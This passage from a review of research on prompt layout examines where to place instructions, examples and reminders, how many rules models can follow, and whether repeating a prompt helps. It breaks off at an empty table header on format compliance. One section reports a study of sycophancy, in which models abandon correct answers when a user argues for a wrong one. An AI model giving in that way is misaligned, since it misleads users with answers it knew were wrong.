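Many models also give a large share of their attention to the first token, called an attention sink, regardless of its meaning. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that the first token received almost 80% of Llama 3.1 405B's attention in a typical prompt. This token is usually a special marker for the start of the text, so an instruction at the top of the system message does not receive this attention just by coming first.

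A large weight also does not necessarily mean a large effect. Each layer contains several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights. The output of a head is

α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

where αⱼ is the weight on token j and vⱼ is its value vector, the information that the token contributes. The weights have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute must still put its weight somewhere. To take invented numbers, a weight of 0.8 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a weight of 0.1 on one of length 3 contributes 0.3. In a head of Gemma 7B that Barbero and colleagues examined, the first token had the smallest value vector. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also reports unusually small value vectors for first tokens.

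Sinks can still matter indirectly. When Barbero and colleagues removed the start marker from Gemma 7B, changing one word had a larger effect on the representations of other tokens. Salvatore and colleagues eliminated primacy by disrupting the attention layers with strong sinks in their models, which is causal evidence that those layers contribute to it. But they disrupted whole layers, and recall often fell across the entire list, so the sink itself may not have been responsible.

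*RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) tested whether attention weights reveal which tokens affect an answer. The researchers replaced individual tokens in prompts of up to about 300 tokens, measured how the model's preference for the answer changed, and compared these effects with several attention-based scores. One common score, attention flow, adds up the routes by which information could pass from a token to the answer. For the Qwen3 models, it ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts, while the measured effects had almost no relation to position.

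The reason is that early tokens have far more routes to the answer. In a model with 28 layers, the token just before the answer position has 28 routes, and a token 100 positions back has about 3 × 10²⁷. A score based only on the strongest route correlated with the measured effects at 0.52 to 0.68, much better than a score that adds up all the routes. Attention therefore contains information about influence, but adding up all the routes mostly measures position. Herasimchyk and colleagues' curves are averages over many texts, so they can show a general tendency but not which sentence decided a particular answer.

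Two of Ok and Lee's measurements need the same caution. Attention to the options rose from layer to layer when the passage came last and fell when it came first. In a gradient-based estimate of how sensitive the answer is to each token, the passage accounted for 80% of the total when it came first and 34% when it came last. Both results fit the causal-attention account, but the blocking and patching experiments are stronger evidence because they change the model's computation rather than only describe it. Similarly, a chart showing strong attention to "Use only the provided labels" would not establish that the rule affects the output. Removing the rule and rerunning the same stories would be a better test.

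## Is an instruction followed better before the material or after it?

The "position" of an instruction can mean its place relative to the material, its place in the list of rules, or its slot, which is the system message, the user message or the description of a tool (a function that the model can call). The BFRS rule "Use only the provided labels", for example, could go above or below the news story, first or last among the rules, and in any of the three slots. One edit often changes several kinds of position at once. Moving a rule from the user message to the system message usually also puts it further from the material, so a researcher can mistake an effect of distance for an effect of the message's role.

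### What developers recommend

For prompts with long material, OpenAI recommends putting GPT-4.1's instructions both above and below the material, or above it if they appear only once. Anthropic has recommended putting instructions for its Claude models below the material. In documentation quoted in Willison (2024), *Long context prompting tips*, it advises users to put documents of more than about 20,000 tokens near the top, above the query, the instructions and any examples. Anthropic reported that putting the query at the end improved response quality by up to 30% in its tests, especially with several complex documents.

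"Up to 30%" describes the best case, and the quoted advice doesn't give an average or describe the tests. OpenAI published no figures, so outsiders can't check either claim or tell whether the two companies measured the same thing.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic's figure is for the query and OpenAI's advice is about instructions. A prompt about a contract, for example, can put standing rules above the contract and the specific question below it. OpenAI's sample layout is similar, with the role, instructions, output format and examples above the material and final instructions below. But someone who wants to state a rule only once still gets contradictory advice.

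OpenAI also says that when two instructions conflict, GPT-4.1 usually follows the later one. A single instruction may still work better above the material, because this tendency applies only to conflicts. It could matter when the material itself contains requests. If a customer's email asks for a reply in French, the model might follow that request instead of a language rule placed above the email.

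OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*, a guide to a later model, recommends an order for a different reason. It puts the parts of a prompt that stay the same first and the parts that change last, so that software can reuse its earlier work on an identical beginning. This reuse, called caching, saves time and money. A researcher coding thousands of stories with the BFRS prompt would put the codebook first, because it stays the same while the story changes. Someone asking fifty questions about one contract would put the contract first. The best order for caching therefore depends on whether the instructions or the material stay the same, regardless of which order is more accurate.

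### Moving an instruction or a set of examples

In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) placed the same instruction either before or after a question. The instruction told models to think step by step and put the final answer in a box. They tested four models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each model answered each problem 64 times.

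Moving the instruction changed every score by less than 2 points, and the models usually did slightly better when it came after the problem. When the researchers reran the same prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model's scores changed by up to 1.4 points and the other models' by at most 0.1. The effect could therefore be noise for the 7-billion-parameter model and small but real for the others, although a single rerun is a rough measure of noise. Changing the order of the options or the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice science test mostly shifted scores by more than 5 points.

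This is weak evidence about long documents. Competition problems are short, so the instruction was close to the answer in both positions. The models were also trained to reason step by step, so the request to box the answer may have been the only part of the instruction that changed what they did.

The placement of worked examples has larger effects. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) gave ten models five solved examples and a new question. They put the same block of examples at the start or end of either the system message or the user message. Only the end of the user message comes after the question.

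Averaged across the models, accuracy was highest with the examples at the start of the system message on all four classification and multiple-choice datasets with reported averages. Putting the examples after the question usually gave the worst results. With Llama 3 3B, moving them from the first position to the last cut the share of improved answers from 42% to 11% on school mathematics and from 49% to 1% on one set of news summaries. The largest models were less consistent. With Llama 3 70B, the same move raised that share from 21.5% to 88% on the mathematics problems, and Qwen 72B did marginally better on one science test with the examples at the end.

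The size of the effect is uncertain. Cobbina and Zhou report gains of up to 6 points in their abstract, but in their introduction they mention accuracy swings of up to 20% and later 50 percentage points. They also counted a summary as changed if its word-overlap score moved by more than 0.05, which ordinary rewording could cause. The direction of the effect is more credible than any of these numbers.

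Examples at the end might also do badly because they separate the question from the answer, and each one contains a question of its own. Models may answer one of those questions instead of the real one, as they often did with the filler problems in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. If so, these results are little evidence about a late rule such as "Use only the provided labels", which a model can't mistake for another story to classify.

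### System message, user message or tool description

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) compared putting a block of rules in the system message with putting it at the top of the user message. Five models had to write a short essay while following the rules, such as a required first word or a ban on certain words. The rules came before the essay task in both cases, so the text order was the same and the main difference was which message contained the rules.

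With 160 rules, moving the rules from the system message to the user message raised the share followed by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered the share by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no detectable difference for Claude Sonnet 5. OpenAI states that system messages have priority, but this applies when messages conflict. None conflicted here, so the priority gives no reason to expect an advantage for the system message.

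The smallest of these effects may not be real. Eliav used Wilson intervals, a standard way to put error bars on a percentage, which assume that each check is independent. But up to 160 checks came from the same essay, so one broken essay could fail many of them together. This sometimes happened with Gemini Flash, which returned a fragment of its internal rule-checking instead of an essay. The differences of 5 to 9 points are more likely to be real, though their error bars would also be wider if each essay, rather than each check, counted as one observation.

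*SCOPE* (2025) shows that following instructions more closely does not always produce more correct answers. It tested putting guidelines in the system message or the user message of an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. On GAIA, a set of questions that require searching and using tools, the agent's accuracy was 32.7% without the guidelines, 46.1% with them in the system message and 41.2% with them in the user message. But the agent made 1,461 errors along the way when the guidelines were in the system message, compared with 1,000 when they were in the user message.

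The paper's explanation, which is plausible but untested, is that the agent followed guidelines in the user message too strictly and stopped exploring too early. The percentages correspond to 76 and 68 right answers out of 165, and chance could easily produce a gap of eight questions. Splitting the guidelines between the two messages scored lower than either placement, at 35.8%, so a mixture doesn't necessarily combine the advantages of both.

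OpenAI reports that passing tool descriptions through the dedicated field, instead of pasting them into the system message, raised GPT-4.1's success rate on a set of software repair tasks by 2%. OpenAI had trained the model on tools supplied through that field, so the gain may come from the familiar format rather than a better position.

### When a format instruction changes the answer

The position of a format request can affect the model's answer, even when the request is unrelated to the subject. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to give up its answer when a user disagrees. The model answered a multiple-choice question, and the user then argued for a wrong option with an invented reason. The researchers asked for a letter-only reply either in the original question or in the user's objection.

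On 36 questions that both models had answered correctly, putting the request in the question made Qwen2.5-3B give up its right answer 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. The difference between the models was statistically significant (p = 0.0059), but the effect for Qwen3-4B alone was not. The wording also varied slightly between the two positions, but that doesn't readily explain the opposite effects.

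A second experiment used free-form questions and varied the position of a request for a concise answer, keeping its wording the same. Putting the request in the question lowered the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave in by 5.1 percentage points and made almost no difference for Qwen3-4B. Among questions that Llama had first answered correctly, the rate fell from 54.7% to 42.8%.

Reply length suggests a possible reason. In the multiple-choice test, Llama's median reply to the objection was one character long when the letter-only request was in the objection, and 284 characters long when it was in the earlier question. A model that can discuss an objection may be better able to resist it. But Llama did not give in significantly less often in that test, so this remains a guess. For classification, a format request just before the answer can remove the model's opportunity to reason, while an earlier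 one may not.

### How many instructions a model can follow

Longer lists make the effect of position harder to study, because models follow a smaller share of the instructions as the list grows. The table shows the percentage of essays in which the models Eliav tested followed every rule, averaged over both positions and four ways of formatting the rules.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
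|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

A model can follow most of its instructions and still rarely follow all of them in one answer. If it follows each of N instructions with probability p, and misses are independent, the chance that it follows all of them is pᴺ. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o, given ten instructions, followed 85% of them on average but followed all ten in only 21% of answers. Independent misses would give 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

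Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than this calculation predicts. If it missed rules independently and at a constant rate, its 23.8% success rate at 40 rules would fall to 0.238², or about 5.7%, at 80 rules. That is about nine of the 160 essays, but none succeeded. Either the model became less likely to follow each rule as the list grew, or the rules became harder to satisfy together.

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy argue for the second explanation in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025). Llama-3.3-70B followed 88% of its instructions when given two and 66% when given ten. The researchers also gave the model each pair of instructions separately and counted how often it missed at least one. They call the total a conflict score, because a pair such as "write at least 300 words" and "do not repeat any word" is hard to satisfy together.

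The average conflict score rose from 0.24 with two instructions to 2.03 with ten, but this is weaker evidence of increasing conflict than it seems. The score is the sum over all pairs divided by the number of instructions, so it should grow about ninefold even if the average pair is no harder, and it grew 8.5-fold. A single difficult instruction also raises the score, even if it conflicts with no other instruction. Among prompts with the same number of instructions, those with higher scores had lower compliance, which is better evidence. But that correlation weakened from −0.79 with two instructions to −0.37 with ten, so conflicts between pairs probably explain only part of the decline in compliance.

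Jaroslawicz and colleagues used more uniform instructions in the benchmark IFScale (2025), where a model writes a business report that must include up to 500 given words. According to Kutomanov, the best of 20 models included 68% of the words when given 500, and most failures were omissions. The words still had to fit into one coherent report, so the task became harder as the list grew.

Kutomanov's own experiment avoided that difficulty. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, had to rewrite a meaningless text using a list of rules that each replaced one word with another. Following one rule never made another harder to follow, and a program checked all 642,430 replacements. The share of correct replacements stayed at or above 95% up to about 37 or 38 rules, or 18 to 19 when every word needed replacing.

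The model made more mistakes when the rules applied more often. With eight rules, it got about half the replacements right when the text had only eight different words, and nearly all of them right when it had 64. The BFRS prompt's twelve entries contain many conditions, but only a few apply to a given story, and the output is a single label. The limits found in essay writing and word replacement are therefore probably too pessimistic for this kind of task, though nobody has measured by how much.

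### First or last in a list

In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write short business texts, such as marketing emails, under 1 to 20 constraints. The system message contained the constraints, and the user message named the product. Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 8B complied more often with constraints near the top of the list, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mixtral-8x7B did better with later ones.

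Their measure mixes position with list length. For position p, it is

compliance at p = times the model followed the constraint at p / responses to prompts with at least p constraints

Comparing compliance by position can suggest a primacy effect where none exists, because later positions occur only in longer lists. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that lists have 1 to 20 constraints, with every length equally common, and that a model follows 95% of constraints in lists of up to 10 and 85% in longer lists, regardless of position. Its compliance would then be 90% at position 1 and 85% at position 20.

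Nearly all the models did comply less when a prompt had more than 15 constraints, so some of the primacy in Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek may come from this averaging. It can't explain the recency in Claude, Gemini and Mixtral, because it lowers average compliance at later positions. But compliance in Claude and Gemini peaked sharply at position 19 and then dropped at position 20. The result for the last position comes from only about 200 prompts, and the constraints differ greatly in difficulty, so an uneven mix of constraints could cause such jumps.

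Elder and colleagues found no consistent relationship between an instruction's position in a list of up to ten and whether models followed it. Instructions in the middle generally did no worse than those at the ends. They report this in a single paragraph without figures. The result appears to contradict Purpura and colleagues, but both groups tested Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral-8x7B, so different models can't be the reason.

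The two findings may still be compatible. Elder and colleagues were looking for a relationship that holds across models, and there is none if Llama favours early instructions and Mixtral favours late ones. The effects may also be too small to see in a list of ten.

Kutomanov's results support the second possibility, at least for GPT-4o mini. The rules were in random order, and the statistical model estimated the effect of a rule's place in the list separately from the effect of the list's length. Being among the first eight rules made almost no difference. After that, later rules did increasingly badly, with a fitted loss for rule number r of about

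0.041 × (r^0.74 − 1)

on the log-odds scale. The measured loss for rules 65 to 128 was 1.05, which would lower a 95% chance of a right replacement to about 87%. These late rules were the closest ones to the text, so being near the material did not help them.

IFScale shows a similar change as the list of instructions gets longer. According to Kutomanov's summary, models made errors about equally often in the first and last thirds of short lists. At 150 to 200 instructions, they made noticeably more errors in the last third. Near 500, the errors were spread evenly again, presumably because the models were failing throughout the list.

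An older experiment by Li and colleagues, also in Kutomanov's review, suggests that whether early or late instructions are followed better depends on the model, even when the task is the same. Given lists of 3 to 20 words to include in a text, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B included the early words more often, while Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B favored the late ones. These models are obsolete, but the results cast doubt on any general rule about putting the most important instruction first or last.

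### Why the results disagree

Differences between models are the best-supported explanation. Eliav's five models received the same kinds of rules and the same programmatic checks, yet the better position differed between Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash. Neither developer nor size consistently predicted the effect. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no effect where Claude Haiku did, and two Qwen models of similar size showed opposite effects, although one of the effects was small. A prompt layout's success with one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work well with that model's successor.

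Prompt length explains some of the remaining differences. Position can have little effect in a short prompt, such as a list of eight rules or a one-paragraph mathematics problem. The task also matters. Llama 3 70B benefited from late examples in mathematics but did best on news classification with examples at the end of the system message. Noise could explain the smallest differences, such as some of the shifts on AIME and the eight-question gap on GAIA, but not the large changes with worked examples.

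These experiments don't settle the disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic, because none of them compared the same instruction above and below a long document. Zhu and colleagues used short questions, Eliav kept the rules before the task, and Purpura and colleagues kept every constraint in the system message. A direct test would place the same rule above or below the same long contracts, score both compliance and accuracy, and rerun one layout unchanged to measure random variation.

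## Does stating an instruction at both ends help?

To show that repetition helps, an experiment has to compare two copies of an instruction with one copy in the better position. Otherwise, the second copy may help only because the first was badly placed. In the mathematics experiment with filler problems, adding a copy at the end made up for placing the problem in the middle, but a single copy at the end did about as well. OpenAI reports that placing instructions at both ends worked better than using either position alone in its own tests, but it gives no figures.

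Published experiments also differ in what they repeat, from a one-sentence reminder to the whole prompt, and a result for one may not hold for the others.

### A reminder about a format rule

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether models keep to a format rule when they have other work to do. Mittal took 90 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or writing only in capitals. Each prompt combined a short writing task with one of 15 types of rule. Mittal then added a second task after the first: a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one to five school mathematics problems, or a news article to summarize. Three models answered over 8,000 prompts in total.

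A second version of the prompt began with the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION:" and the rule, followed by the added task and a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions above. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the rule, first with the original prompt and then with this version.

| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
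| Trivia question | 82.2 → 93.3 | 83.0 → 92.2 | 87.8 → 92.2 |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0 → 94.8 | 77.4 → 92.2 | 86.2 → 93.3 |
| One mathematics problem | 83.6 → 94.8 | 78.5 → 91.5 | 81.9 → 90.0 |
| Three mathematics problems | 71.1 → 95.6 | 84.4 → 100.0 | 84.4 → 100.0 |
| Five mathematics problems | 66.7 → 92.6 | 72.2 → 100.0 | 70.4 → 98.1 |
| News article | 77.5 → 98.4 | 78.9 → 100.0 | 86.8 → 100.0 |

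In the original version, the added task lowered compliance by 1 to 20 points. The largest drop, for o4-mini with five problems, was based on about 54 answers and was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). DeepSeek's drops of 6 to 12 points after a single added question are better supported (p < 0.001).

Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the answer. With one mathematics problem added, compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points for DeepSeek and 17 for the other two models. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words fell by at most 11 points. Each type of rule had only six prompts, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure. Mittal's explanation is that a ban applies at every token, while a closing phrase matters only once, hundreds of tokens after the instruction.

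The failures suggest a simpler explanation, that the models may have taken the rule to cover only the writing task it came with. That is a reasonable reading of some of these prompts. One prompt asked for a rap song ending in "Peace!" with nothing after it, and then for a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended the song correctly but then wrote the summary, which broke the rule. DeepSeek rewrote a sentence without commas, as another prompt asked, but used two commas while solving the mathematics problem. Mittal read all 187 answers in which a model did the added task correctly but broke a rule it had followed without that task. For 169 of them, the category Mittal assigned describes an answer that followed the rule in one part and broke it in another.

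The version with the reminder left out the writing task, which affects the comparison. With a trivia question added, answers averaged 558 tokens in the original version and 248 in the version with the reminder. When answering a single task, a model has far fewer chances to follow a rule in one part of its answer and drop it in another.

The two versions therefore differ in four ways: the heading, the separate statement of the rule, the reminder, and the missing writing task. Mittal acknowledges that the experiment did not test the parts of the new prompt separately, but still credits the recovery to "a single reminder sentence". The experiment can't show that the reminder caused the recovery. It also can't show that repetition did, because the reminder only referred back to the rule.

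### Switching only the reminder on and off

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of the reminder. Mittal asked for a short paragraph on a neutral topic under one, two, three or five format rules, together with zero, one or three math problems. Half of the prompts ended with a reminder. An answer counted as a success only if it followed every rule.

The reminder raised the success rate from 77.0% to 82.8% for o4-mini, from 77.5% to 79.2% for DeepSeek and from 91.7% to 94.2% for Llama. With about 120 prompts per setting, the gains are roughly seven, two and three extra successes. The average gain is 3.3 points with a margin of error of about 5, so the true effect could be zero or a useful few points. It is very unlikely to be as large as the 13 to 18 point improvement in compliance from the full package in the main experiment.

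Mittal concludes that a reminder works for one rule but becomes unreliable for several, because its effect ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 30 across combinations of rules and problems. But each combination had only ten prompts, so two or three answers could produce changes that large. And with a single rule, the models already followed it 80% to 100% of the time without a reminder in the reported conditions, so there was little to improve.

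In the smaller experiment, with one rule, three mathematics problems and no heading or reminder, compliance was 94% for o4-mini, 80% for DeepSeek and 100% for Llama. In the original version of the main experiment, with the same number of problems, it was 71%, 84% and 84%. Stating the rule separately may therefore account for most of the improvement in o4-mini and Llama. The comparison is rough because the smaller experiment left out four types of rule, including the closing phrase and JSON, which had produced the largest drops.

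The BFRS prompt already states its format rules separately, so the full package may help it less than Mittal's main results suggest. However, its ban on other text requires the model to stop after writing the label, and rules of that kind failed most often. Mistral-7B's tendency to add an explanation and a note fits that pattern.

### The fall from 93% to 27%

Mittal also reports that format rules reduced o4-mini's accuracy in mathematics from 93% to 27%, but the 93% is for prompts with one problem and no rule, while the 27% is for prompts with three problems and a rule. When prompts had one problem, adding a rule lowered accuracy by 7.4 points for o4-mini (to 85.9%), 3.4 for DeepSeek and 11.1 for Llama. Mittal did not test prompts with three problems and no rule.

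Having more problems probably explains some of the remaining drop, but not all of it. If o4-mini solved each problem with probability 0.933 and had to get all three right, it would succeed 0.933³, or about 81%, of the time. Accuracy then rose to 53.7% with five problems, which is hard to explain if the difficulty of following a format caused the drop. The scoring may have contributed, because Mittal's program took the last number in an answer as the solution and could mark a correct answer wrong if a format rule led the model to write another number after it.

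### Repeating the whole prompt

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested sending the entire prompt twice in a row, repeating the material and the question as well as the instruction. Every token in the second copy can therefore draw on the complete first copy.

They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, on seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and they ran each of these both with the question before the options and with the options first, making 70 tests in all. When they asked the models not to reason first, repetition was significantly better in 47 of the tests and significantly worse in none.

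The threshold for significance was p < 0.1, more lenient than the usual 0.05. At that threshold, chance alone would produce about seven significant results in 70 tests, split between gains and losses. The observed 47 significant gains and no significant losses are far beyond that, even though the tests share models and questions and so are not independent. Some of the 47 gains may still be due to chance.

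The choice of tasks inflates the count more than the threshold does. Two of the seven benchmarks were list tasks that Leviathan and colleagues designed to show the benefit of repetition. In one, the model had to give the 25th of 50 names, and repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.3% to 97.3%. All seven models gained strongly on both tasks. If all 14 of those tests were wins, there were 33 wins in the other 56, which is still a good result but less overwhelming.

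Accuracy did not improve when the researchers added periods to make the prompt as long as the repeated one, so length alone did not produce the gain. Gains were larger when the options came before the question, as causal attention would predict, because the options can then draw on the question only in the second copy. Ok and Lee found something similar when they repeated only the options after a passage.

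When the researchers asked the models to think step by step, repetition won 5 tests, lost 1 and tied 22. They think this is because reasoning often begins by restating the prompt, so the model makes its own second copy. More recent measurements in *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) fit this explanation. With an 8,000-token prompt, between 20% and 44% of the three-word sequences in models' reasoning came directly from the prompt. At 64,000 tokens, the share was 30% for Claude and 71% for Qwen-3.5-Plus. This doesn't prove that the copies help, but it suggests that an extra copy in the prompt may be redundant.

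A classification prompt that requires only a label is closer to the condition without reasoning, unless the model reasons before it writes the visible answer. Users can turn this reasoning on or off in many current models, so repetition might help the same BFRS prompt in one setting and not in the other.

Leviathan and colleagues measured accuracy and answer length, which did not increase. They did not report how often models broke the requested format or named an unavailable option, so their results are only indirect evidence about the valid rate and off-list labels.

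### Newer models

Leviathan and colleagues ran their tests in February and March 2025, and all seven models are now old. In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated whole prompts with three small models. Qwen 2.5-3B's average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 66.9% to 68.5%, but its accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 62.5% to 60.3%. On the same test, Gemma 4-E4B, the only model of the three from 2026, fell from 74.0% to 72.9%, while Llama 3.2-3B gained 0.7 points. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so Qwen's 2.2-point loss is unlikely to be chance. The absence of losses in Leviathan and colleagues' tests evidently does not extend to every model.

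On a test of long inputs, Qwen also gained 1.5 points at 4,000 tokens and 2.3 at 8,000, but nothing at 16,000. This result comes from one small model, so it is weak evidence that repetition stops helping in long prompts generally.

Widjaja and colleagues then repeated only the 15% or so of tokens that a small add-on network estimated would be hardest for the model to predict from the preceding text. They introduced these tokens with an instruction to pay attention to key tokens. Average accuracy was 68.3%, almost the same as with a full second copy. In a separate comparison, repeating random or easily predicted tokens helped much less. The choice of tokens to repeat therefore seems to matter more than their number, which is mildly encouraging for short reminders. However, the selected tokens came from all over the prompt, while a reminder usually repeats only an instruction.

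The evidence from recent commercial models comes from questions about images. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated both the image and the question. Average scores over 12 benchmarks rose by 1.7 points for GPT-5.4 mini, 1.1 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. All nine open models in the main comparison also improved on average, by 0.1 to 1.4 points. These gains are small but consistent. Unlike Leviathan and colleagues' main results, they appeared with prompts that allowed the models to reason.

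The reason may be that a model can restate a question while reasoning but cannot restate an image. Reasoning adds text tokens and leaves the image's representations as they were before the model saw the question. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that when models could reason, the gain from repeating text alone shrank, while the gain from repeating the image and question together stayed about the same. The finding about repeating text alone is the relevant one for text prompts.

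They also found that placing a blank image between two copies of the question could improve reasoning in some models. The blank image contains no information about the task, but the model can use its token positions to store information from the real image and the question. This qualifies the result of the control with periods, because extra tokens can apparently help in some cases. Part of the benefit of repeating a prompt may therefore come from giving the model more positions for storing information.

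### Repeating only the question

Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, found no significant gain from repeating only the question. They gave five models passages from three reading tests and stated the question one, three or five times. The largest improvement was 6 points, for Llama 3.1 8B answering from memory without a passage. Leviathan and colleagues also tested two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, so the different results are not mainly due to different models.

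A better explanation is that the two groups repeated different text. When a question follows a passage, the model can already use the whole passage when it processes the question, so a second copy of the question right after the first adds very little. Repeating the whole prompt also adds a second copy of the passage, which the model can process with the question already in context. The two groups also used different tasks, and with 500 questions per dataset, Shaier and colleagues could easily have missed a gain of one or two points in any single comparison.

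Their experiment also directly tested both-ends placement for questions. It compared putting the question only after the passage with putting it both before and after. Across the 15 combinations of model and dataset, the both-ends version scored higher in 3, lower in 8 and the same in 4, and was 0.7 points lower on average. These results make a large benefit unlikely, at least for models of that generation.

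Zhang and colleagues found the same with images. Putting the question both before and after the image did worse on average than putting it only after the image, in each family of open models they tested. Repeating the question twice after the image gained 0.3 points, and repeating the image and question together gained 0.8.

These results are hard to explain with a simple version of the causal-attention account, under which putting the question on both sides should combine the advantages of both positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one reason it may not is that few training prompts begin with the question. Repeating the whole prompt keeps the familiar order and adds the second copy afterwards. If unfamiliarity is the problem, standing instructions should be affected less than questions, because system messages with instructions at the top are common.

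The main exception is the key search in Liu and colleagues' 2023 experiment, where the model had to find an exact string. By analogy, stating an instruction at both ends may help most when the instruction tells the model exactly what to look for, such as every clause that mentions a given company. No one has tested this on current models.

### One instruction in several slots

The closest test with an actual instruction used agents that handle files. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) used tool-call logs to check whether models followed a required procedure, such as opening 50 files one at a time instead of checking them all with a single batch tool. In one experiment of 192 sessions, Shin put the same instruction in the system message, the user message or a tool description, or repeated it. Compliance was 26% with the instruction in the tool description and 65% with it repeated.

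The 39-point gap mostly shows that a tool description is a bad place for such an instruction. Shin also contrasts the 26% with 55%, apparently for instructions outside the tool description. Repetition scored about 10 points higher than that 55%, but with roughly 48 sessions per placement, the difference could be chance. The paper does not give separate results for the system and user messages, so it does not show whether repetition beat the better of the two.

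Shin also reports that the content of the instruction explained four times as much of the variation in compliance as its position. The measure is

η² = variation between the group averages / total variation

and it was 0.358 for content and 0.089 for position. The ratio depends on which versions Shin chose to compare. The content ranged from a plain request to check the files, through a mention of a deadline or a senior auditor, to an explicit ban on batch reading. In the first experiment, none of six models read the files individually after the plain request. With the ban, Claude Sonnet 4 always did and GPT-4o never did. A milder set of wordings would have given content a smaller share. Shin also attributes the 0.358 to one experiment in the main text and to another in the appendix, so the two figures may not come from the same sessions.

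Even so, wording made a large difference, and a change to the tools made a larger one. Removing the batch tool raised compliance from 0% to 75% on average. In another experiment, a single correction during the session restored compliance in all 30 sessions that used the plain request. Rewording a failing instruction, or removing the alternative, may therefore help more than stating it twice. However, Shin's instructions concern a procedure, and a batch tool offers a shortcut that has no real equivalent when a model only has to write a label.

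### What a second copy costs

Repeating instructions makes the input longer, which matters more when the repeated text is a large share of the prompt. In the BFRS prompt, the codebook takes 2,083 tokens and the median story about 36. A second copy of the codebook below the story would nearly double the input, adding about 21 million tokens over 10,000 stories. A 20-word reminder would add about 1%. When a prompt contains a long contract and short instructions, even repeating the instructions in full adds almost nothing to its length.

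Doubling a prompt doubles the memory needed to store its tokens and quadruples the computation in the attention step, because each token can draw on every earlier one. Total computation rises less for short prompts, because attention is only a small part of the work. Widjaja and colleagues estimated that it roughly doubled, from 1.55 to 3.14 trillion operations, for prompts averaging 235 tokens. Leviathan and colleagues measured no increase in response times except for Claude models with very long prompts. Models process the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so extra input usually delays the answer much less than extra output does. A prompt that fills more than half of the context window can't be repeated in full.

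Caching affects whether a second copy of an instruction is worthwhile, because software can reuse its earlier work only up to the first difference between two prompts. If a second copy of the BFRS codebook sits below the story, the model has to process that whole copy again for each new story. The copy's text never changes, but its representations depend on the story above it.

The loss is much larger when the text repeated at both ends is a question that changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose someone asks 50 questions about a 100,000-token contract. If each question also appears above the contract, the prompts differ from the first lines onwards, so the software has to process all 100,000 tokens 50 times instead of once. Putting the standing instructions at both ends and the question only at the end avoids this.

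Two copies can also become inconsistent. If a researcher adds a thirteenth category to the BFRS entries but forgets to update a list of labels repeated at the bottom, the prompt contradicts itself. OpenAI says GPT-4.1 usually follows the later of two conflicting instructions, so the model might use the outdated list. The new category would then be missing from the results without any output looking wrong. Inserting both copies from the same stored text prevents this. So does a reminder that refers to "the labels above" without listing them, although Mittal's smaller experiment gives little reason to expect such a reminder to help much.

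## How often do models break a requested format, and how can it be enforced?

A model can break a requested format no matter how often the prompt repeats the request. In recent tests that relied only on a request in the prompt, the share of valid outputs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the task and the format.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared JSON with XML, Markdown and LaTeX. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) covers small models that had to answer in JSON. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as extracting the data from a receipt. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models, all of which produced readable JSON more than 84% of the time. It retested three of them on 115 items from audio sources, with and without the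 developer's own service enforcing the schema. The table shows the percentage of outputs that were valid.

| Source | Model or format | Request alone | With constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
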